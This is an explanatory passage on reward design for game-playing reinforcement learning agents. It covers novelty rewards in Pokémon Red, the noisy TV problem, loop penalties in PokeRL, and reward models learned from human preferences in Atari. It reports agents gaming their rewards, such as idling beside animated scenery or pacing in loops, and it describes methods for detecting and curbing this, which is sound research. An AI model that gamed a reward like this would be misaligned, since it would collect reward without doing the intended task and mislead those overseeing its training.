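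Scores on this scale have risen quickly. When BALROG appeared in November 2024, the best model averaged about 1.6%. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) reported a best episode of 25.7% for a language model that could write code to search a complete log of its game. When a model played the same dungeon five times and kept its log, its best episode reached 40.8%. These are best results rather than averages, and the newer models had tools that the 2024 models lacked, so the comparison overstates how much the models themselves improved.

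OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won NetHack on September 21, 2026, on its third attempt and after 37,140 turns, Kenny (2026) reports in *An LLM Beat NetHack*. It connected to the game through software it had written itself and played a Valkyrie, one of the easier characters. Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026), in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, point out that wins by AI models and hand-written programs have depended on easy characters and lucky dungeons. Their own company's search software, guided by AI agents, finds a way to win in nearly 80% of dungeons within five minutes.

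Once a model wins some of its games, it can learn from a reward of 1 for winning, so the designer may not need the score at all. But the reward would still be very sparse, because the model would get only one number for tens of thousands of turns.

### Novelty rewards and the flowers in Pokémon

A novelty reward is given to the agent for reaching places or seeing screens it hasn't met before, on the assumption that an agent that keeps finding new things will also find the way forward. The designer doesn't have to list the important events. Dharmaraja, the winner of the Sonic contest, added one. A novelty reward seems immune to farming because the agent can earn it only once per screen.

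Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red by rewarding it for finding new screens, a project he described in a 2023 video. His software compared each screen with those it had stored. If enough pixels differed, it rewarded the agent and stored the new screen. The agent stayed beside animated water and flowers, where the picture kept changing, instead of exploring the rest of the game. Whidden solved this by increasing the number of pixels that had to differ for a screen to count as new.

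The agent was rewarded for new pictures, which the designer had treated as new places. But in a town with moving scenery, one place can produce many different pictures. If only the water moved, and its animation had 8 frames, the agent would run out of new pictures after 8. If three people also wandered around, each among 20 squares, there could be as many as 8 × 20 × 20 × 20 = 64,000. Each picture earns a reward only once, but the agent could keep finding new ones throughout an episode of tens of thousands of steps.

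The higher threshold works because walking changes far more of the screen than a few flowers do. A Game Boy screen has 160 × 144 pixels, and one square of the map takes up 16 × 16 of them, or about 1%. If a new screen had to differ by more than 5%, four squares of flowers could change completely without earning a reward. Walking scrolls the whole background, so a new area still differs enough to count as new.

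The same threshold hides small changes that matter, such as an item disappearing from the ground when the player picks it up, which may affect only one square. A higher threshold also doesn't filter out changes that fill the screen, such as the start of a battle. A designer can avoid the problem of animated scenery by rewarding new map positions instead of new pictures, because the number of positions is limited and animation doesn't add to it. PokeRL gives 0.5 points for the first visit to each position.

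Neither version rewards the agent for taking the parcel back to Pallet Town, because the agent has already seen the route. Like the maximum-distance reward, a novelty reward removes the penalty for going back but doesn't guide the agent there. It also treats a necessary errand the same as a pointless walk through familiar streets.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* treats the Pokémon case as a natural example of the "noisy TV" problem and identifies the changing scenery as bushes. In the original experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching situations where it could not predict what it would see next. They put a television showing random images in a maze, and the agent stayed to watch because the images never became predictable and so kept producing reward.

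A system that learns to predict animated water will soon stop rewarding it, but no amount of learning makes a random image predictable, so the two problems need different fixes. Random network distillation (RND) is less prone to the second problem. It trains one neural network to imitate the output of another, which is randomly initialised and never changes. The reward is the size of the imitation error, which is usually large for unfamiliar screens. The first network can learn the second's output because it is always the same for a given screen. However, agents trained this way may start taking risks once they run out of easily found novelty.

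A novelty reward can also lower an agent's success without creating a loop. Wang and colleagues tested the novelty reward RND on a small version of DoorKey that agents solved in 99.8% of episodes without added reward. Success fell to 13.2% when they multiplied the novelty reward by 0.1, but was 100% when they multiplied it by 0.01. On a larger version, none of the three weights tested raised success above 1%. A designer therefore has to tune the size of a novelty reward even if the agent can't farm it.

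As an alternative to tuning, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* converts the novelty reward into potential-based form. In DoorKey and a task with a cliff, the converted rewards kept agents from settling on a worse policy and sometimes sped up training. Like any potential-based reward, they don't stop an agent from farming the score if it could do so without them.

### Penalties for repetition

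The most direct remedy is to detect loops and penalise them. Mudireddy and Patibandla did this after their first Pokémon Red agents paced between two squares, pressed the same button repeatedly or stood still. They trained PPO agents on three early tasks: leaving the player's house, reaching the tall grass outside town and winning the first battle against a rival.

PokeRL uses three penalties against loops and a fourth against pressing one button repeatedly. Each can also punish useful play.

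| What the software watches | When it penalises the agent | Useful play that may trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to each square | After more than three visits, and more heavily after more than five | Using the same doorway on every trip to heal |
| The last 20 actions | When they repeat a pattern, such as alternating A and B | Working through menus |
| Recent positions | When the agent keeps returning to a small area | Searching a small room |
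| Presses of the same button in a row | 0.1 points after three presses, with a further 0.2 after five | Reading a conversation or repeating an attack |

Mudireddy and Patibandla defined a loop episode as one in which the agent visited a single position more than 10 times or the software detected a repeated action pattern more than 20 times. Loop episodes made up 41.2% of 1,000 episodes without the penalties and 4.7% of 1,000 episodes with them.

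The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but it shows only that the agents did less of what the software penalised, because the definition of looping covers almost the same behaviour as the first two penalties. An agent that wandered around a wide circuit and passed each square ten times would not count as looping, but one that solved its task after crossing a doorway 11 times would.

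PokeRL doesn't compare how often agents complete their tasks with and without the penalties, which would be a better test. With the full system, agents left the house in about 65% of episodes, reached the grass in about 60% and won the battle in about half. These results show that agents can learn under the penalties, but they don't show whether the penalties helped.

The reward may have caused some of the loops. PokeRL gives 0.2 points for each unit of distance moved, in any direction, so an agent that paces between two squares earns 0.2 points a step, much as the simulated bicycle earned reward by circling. Most of the penalties are between 0.02 and 0.2 points. One of these can at best cancel the reward for moving, so the agent loses points by pacing only if several apply together. Removing the reward for distance would remove this source of farming without loop detection, and the agent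 would still earn reward for new positions.

Two smaller bonuses could also encourage loops. The agent gets a small bonus for breaking out of a repeated pattern. If that bonus exceeds the penalty, the agent may gain reward by starting a pattern and then stopping. It also gets a small reward when its last several actions include at least four different ones. An agent that walks up, left, down and right meets this condition and returns to where it started. The penalty for repeated visits has to outweigh both this bonus and the reward for moving.

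The penalties can discourage necessary backtracking if the agent has to go back often enough. Delivering the parcel takes the player along the same road three times: north to fetch it, south to deliver it and north again to continue. PokeRL's penalty begins on the fourth visit to a square, so these three trips would not trigger it. A fourth trip, such as going home to heal, would incur a penalty on every square the agent crossed again.

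The penalties may still be small compared with the reward for an important errand. Crossing 30 squares at the largest penalty of 0.2 points each would lose the agent 6 points, while reaching the tall grass earns 20. Pressing A 30 times in a row to get through a battle would lose it between 5 and 8 points, while winning earns 50. But an agent that hasn't yet won a battle receives only the penalties. During testing, a person sometimes had to step in to get the agent through conversations. The penalty for pressing A repeatedly may have contributed, although Mudireddy and Patibandla do not give a cause.

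The size of the visit penalty is hard to get right. Larger penalties made training collapse, so the researchers reduced them by about a factor of ten. The problem would grow in a longer game, because the visit counts never fall within an episode. After several hours of Pokémon, almost every street in a central town would carry a penalty. The designer could count only recent visits, or clear the counts whenever the agent reaches a new milestone. Each milestone gives a reward only once, so the agent couldn't keep clearing the counts to repeat the same loop indefinitely.

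As with the maximum-distance reward, the agent needs to know where it has been, so PokeRL gives it a map of the squares it has visited. The map doesn't record how often the agent has visited each square, so it doesn't show when the next visit will bring a penalty. In a separate comparison over 300,000 steps, adding the map raised the average number of different positions per episode from 34.2 to 48.1. This is better evidence of improved exploration than the count of loop episodes, because the comparison changed one component and measured how much ground the agent covered.

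### Human judgement as a remedy

All these methods depend on a designer predicting what should earn reward. A person who watches the agent can often recognise a loop without having predicted it. In 2016, OpenAI proposed using a little human feedback to stop its boat from circling. It also warned that a reward function learned by a neural network might have "unnatural" regions of high reward that matched no reasonable goal.

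Researchers soon tested such learned rewards on Atari games. In the usual method, a person watches two short clips of the agent, each a second or two long, and chooses the better one. A neural network called a reward model learns to give each step a reward. If the rewards in clips A and B add up to R(A) and R(B), the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities match the person's choices. The agent then learns to maximise the predicted reward.

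*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) also describes a loop in Pong, which arose when all the feedback was collected before the agent's training instead of throughout it. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the same rally could repeat endlessly.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine games. They then stopped updating the reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than those whose reward models had kept learning, because they had found behaviour that raised the predicted reward while lowering the real score. Some of these exploits were loops, including the Private Eye detective who paced below the suspect's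 window.

Part of the problem is that a short clip leaves out what happened earlier. A clip of the detective almost catching the suspect deserves a better rating than one of him wandering an empty street. But a near miss looks the same on his first attempt as on his hundredth, so fair ratings may teach the reward model to reward every one. A person who saw the whole episode would notice the repetition, but a reward model that sees only a few frames still couldn't represent it.

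A person's choices between clips of equal length also don't determine whether the agent should end the episode, so the designer has to decide this separately. If the reward model added 1 point to every step, both clips would gain the same amount and the predicted choices would stay the same. But the extra points could make an endless loop worth more than finishing, as in the imitation experiments by Jena and colleagues.

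Collecting human feedback throughout training helps because a person can mark an exploit as bad once the agent starts using it. Ibarz and colleagues found that this could close such loopholes, although performance sometimes dropped for a while first. OpenAI's suggestion was therefore reasonable, but the timing of the feedback matters as well as the amount. A few judgements could have lowered the reward for circling in the lagoon if they were made after the boat discovered it, but might have had no effect if made earlier. Someone would still have had to watch for the next exploit.

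More recent work has automated part of this supervision. Wang and colleagues trained an agent for 500 episodes on a reward function written by a language model, then compared the agent's average reward with its success rate. If the average reward was above 0.5 points but the success rate was below 20%, the software sent the language model a warning that the agent might be collecting reward without completing the task. The model could then revise its function up to three times.

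On the larger DoorKey puzzle, agents succeeded in 2.3% of episodes without an added reward, 58.3% with the language model's first attempt at one, and 97.6% after revisions. When the model received the numbers but no description of common faults, success after revision was only 68.6%. However, the first attempts used a less informative prompt. When both methods received the same guidance, revising showed no statistically reliable benefit in any of six comparisons across three language models and two puzzles. Telling the model about common faults at the start may therefore account for much of the improvement.

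The warning could also be wrong. In a small test with three training runs per version, removing the warning raised success on another puzzle, KeyCorridor, from 71% to 100%. An agent may earn a lot of reward but rarely succeed because it is farming, or because it has learned the first half of the task and needs more time. Watching a few episodes would usually show which.
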